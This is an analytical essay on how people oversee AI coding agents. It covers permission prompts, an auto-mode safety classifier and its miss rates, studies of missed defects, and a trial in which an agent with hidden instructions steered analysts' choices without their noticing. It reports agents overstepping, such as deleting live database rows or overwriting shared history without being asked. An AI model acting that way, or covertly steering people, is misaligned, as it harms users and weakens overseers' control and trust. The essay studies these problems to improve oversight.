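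- *Approving the plan.* The agent describes what it intends to do, and the programmer accepts the plan or asks for changes.
- *Approving each action.* The agent stops before a command and shows a permission prompt. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.
- *Interrupting.* The agent works without asking, and the programmer stops it if something looks wrong.
- *Reviewing the result.* The programmer inspects or tests the finished code.

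Someone reviewing an agent's code has to search as well as decide, because a defect could be anywhere in it. Someone answering a permission prompt doesn't have to search, because the command is on the screen, but must know what the command will affect.

Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These prompts make it impossible to start a large task and walk away, and they lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Many users avoided the prompts by writing rules that allowed whole classes of commands, or by switching the checks off. In 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which an AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August.

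### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with data on how users responded to permission prompts and plans. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex and review plans more carefully.

The approval rate is weak evidence for this because most commands are safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do. A reviewer who stopped every dangerous command but also rejected 2.9% of the safe ones would approve 97%. A reviewer who stopped only 14% of the dangerous commands and rejected 3% of the safe ones would also approve 97%. These last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops about seven times as many dangerous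 commands as the other.

The comparison with plans is also inconclusive. People can reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and they have many more reasons to dislike a plan than to forbid a command that lists files. A 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they notice the dangerous steps.

### A planted dangerous command

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier.

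| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have stopped 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. As with two inspectors of circuit boards, the second check is least effective on the cases that the first one misses.

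Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, though each person saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them fastest from the start.

A more serious objection to the 13.6% figure is that the testers had no stake in the code. They may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer with a real customer database has a strong reason to read a command that would delete it, and knows better which files matter. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so we can't calculate their sensitivity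 (d') or tell whether they failed to recognise danger or hardly looked.

The experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of how often working developers would approve a disastrous command. The comparison is more reliable because the gap is so large. Even if developers protecting their own work were three times as careful as the testers, they would stop only 41% of such commands.

### Harm in real sessions

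The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

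This evidence is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when changing important live systems, so manual sessions may have included more of the work that could cause serious harm. Manual mode also often let some shell commands run without approval, because by June about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing this. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules.

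For the comparison to favour auto mode, the safety systems must also flag manual and auto mode sessions in about the same way, and Anthropic did not report how many of each they flagged. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 63 of them, both modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

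Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, since it reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes, and an agent that works for hours without stopping is a more attractive product. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the main conclusion but asked for more outside confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. His preferred protection is to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

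Together, the experiment and the flagged sessions are good evidence that auto mode is safer than permission prompts as most people use them. They don't show that it is safer than a developer who reads every command carefully, because neither included a group known to do that.

### What the classifier gets wrong

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check, since the programmer can undo such edits later. The classifier checks other actions, including most shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse can't affect its decision as it could affect that of a person at a permission prompt.

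The check has two stages. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. As with the "both" rule in circuit-board inspection, an action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so there are fewer false alarms but more misses. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

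In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the agent might do so by overwriting the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Deciding whether a vague instruction covers a drastic action requires judging what the user meant, and the user is best placed to do that.

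The classifier's false alarms do less harm than those at an airport. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt and requires no human attention. The user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because no one has to see hundreds of false alarms, users are unlikely to start ignoring them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

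The same document calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement gives similar advice, although the product now starts in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. People doing high-stakes work therefore have to recognize that it is high-stakes and remember to change the setting.

### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

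Users had been giving up step-by-step approval well before the default changed. In February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their Claude Code sessions. By 750 sessions, they used it in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

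Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions may come from more people using automatic approval rather than from closer watching. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt it. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve by hand and 21% when they don't. If the share of automatically approved turns doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though no one is watching more closely. These rates are invented, but this explanation fits Anthropic's figures as well as Anthropic's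 own does.

People's reasons for interrupting an agent also suggest that they do so mainly to steer its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons, perhaps because harmful actions are rare or because a destructive command finishes before anyone can react.

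The agent can also stop to ask a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent has good reason to be uncertain, but a person who waits for them relies on the agent to detect its own mistakes. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

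### Silent defects in finished code

Reviewing the result is usually the programmer's last chance to find a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. In their main experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

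People readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they repaired only 28 of the 71 defects (39%) that the checks did not flag. Rarity does not explain the low repair rate, because two-thirds of all the tasks began with some defect. People would probably do worse at work, where most of an agent's output is sound.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required test, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

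| What happened to the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Missed, without any evidence that could have revealed it | 34 |
| Missed, although a test had revealed it | 5 |
| Noticed but not repaired | 4 |
| Repaired | 28 |

In Drury's terms, most failures were failures of search. People looked in the wrong place, but they usually understood the right evidence when they saw it. Some left the search to the agent by asking it to check its own code or write the tests, which can work only if the person knows what the tests leave out.

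People's confidence gave almost no warning of failure. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Gaze was no better as a warning. Across all cases, people who found the defect shifted their eyes less often, but among the 16 who found one silent defect and missed the other, the difference in how often their eyes fixed on a point was in the opposite direction. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure either. People rated themselves as more thorough than usual on the tasks where they found the defect, so a person's rating of their own thoroughness may be informative when compared with their ratings on other tasks.

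The clearest difference was in time. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But people who caught a defect then had to repair it, which may explain some of the extra time.

A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more careful. They repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The improvement between the two halves of the experiment is better supported. People saw their results after the first three tasks, and their repair rate rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they aimed their tests better and read the results more accurately. Their confidence hardly changed, and practice could account for some of the improvement.

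Beginners in Python repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used one agent for a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less of the test.

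The Python tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said that they felt low-stakes and so deserved less effort. The defects also varied in how hard they were to find, with success rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A different set of tasks could have given a very different average, so the 39% is best read as a result for these particular defects. The finding that people felt sure while missing defects is probably more general.

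### Choices with no wrong answer

A reviewer who finds every defect may still overlook the choices an agent has made. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts. They used Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, the agent had a hidden instruction to favour one option, chosen at random. It had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

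In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time; 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Even analysts who had already taken the opposite position switched to the agent's 60% of the time.

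Neither option was wrong and the analysts were new to farming, so this is not over-reliance in the usual sense. Accepting a competent colleague's suggestion on a close call is often sensible. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, although the four earlier choices largely determined it. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. They registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started.

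The agent seems to have improved the analyses in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. An employer would reasonably prefer the assisted work, but a signature on it no longer shows that someone has weighed the options independently. Without instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so several teams that used it could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

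The trial is also relevant to plan approval. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they exercise some choice, but they have little reason to think of another approach when a plan presents a defensible one and gives good reasons for it.

### The case that agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that these failures follow from how companies design agents. The user has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Developers measure success by speed and completed tasks, and leave oversight to the user. Users then take shortcuts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) as finding that experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan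 accurately described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who relied on tests in this way would have missed every silent defect in the Python experiment.

Two longer-term mechanisms also weaken checking. The first, from Bainbridge, is that people lose the skills they need to check the work because the agent now does it. The second is a feedback loop in training. If a company treats users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly will teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking even less likely.

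The argument about attention during a session has good support, but the longer-term claims have less. The feedback loop is a reasoned prediction, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present it as a potential one. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming ability helps people catch defects, so losing it would matter. The people in their experiment who used agents most were no worse at catching defects, but this is only mildly reassuring because the study had 36 participants and did not follow them over time.

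The paper proposes a long list of remedies and recommends using several together. Some of them are:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that users answer fewer prompts.
- Developers define in advance what the agent may do without permission.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output, and give people who miss them a break, another task or more training.
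- People regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The person who approves the work is not someone who benefits from its approval.

The experiments suggest that the first two would bring modest gains. Recording a view first would stop the agent from supplying one where the person had none, but most of the analysts who already had a contrary view gave it up. The Python programmers reviewed finished work in roughly one piece, and they missed most of the silent defects. Such a review also comes too late if the agent has deleted something. Planted errors look more promising, since people in the Python experiment improved after they saw their results. The planted command in Anthropic's study changed only the text of a prompt, which suggests that employers could run such tests without putting anything at risk.

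Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest tracking whether people review faster or object less as they tire. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a programmer who has to spend at least a minute on each review can easily let the minute pass without reading the code.

### The case for giving routine checks to machines

The opposing view is that people should stop doing checks they do badly. Human attention is already scarce where agents do much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

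As a rough calculation, suppose that agents issue 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would stop 83 of the dangerous commands and about 400 safe ones. People who performed like the paid testers would stop about 14 of the dangerous commands and, at five seconds per prompt, would spend 139 hours reviewing all 100,000.

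Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also include automated checks in their list, but for properties that don't require judgement. Checking whether a command deletes a database takes little or no judgement, but deciding whether the user meant to permit the deletion requires it, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its errors on that question. The two positions therefore differ more over which decisions should still reach a person than over whether machines should check commands.

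When the checks are automated, users no longer see individual commands, so they know less about what the agent is doing and have to take over after a series of blocks without having followed the work. They also won't easily notice if the classifier gets worse after an update. This is Bainbridge's problem of who monitors the alarm, and users would find it hard not to become complacent about a check that nearly always works. Someone would have to test the classifier regularly with known dangerous commands, as hospitals should test their AI with known cancers.

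A developer could also send the classifier's blocked commands to a person instead of straight back to the agent. In the example, that person would see about 480 commands instead of 100,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. People find targets more reliably when targets are that common. The reviewer could also say whether they had meant to permit the action. They would still never see the 17 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so the developer would need backups and limits on what the agent can reach to protect against those.
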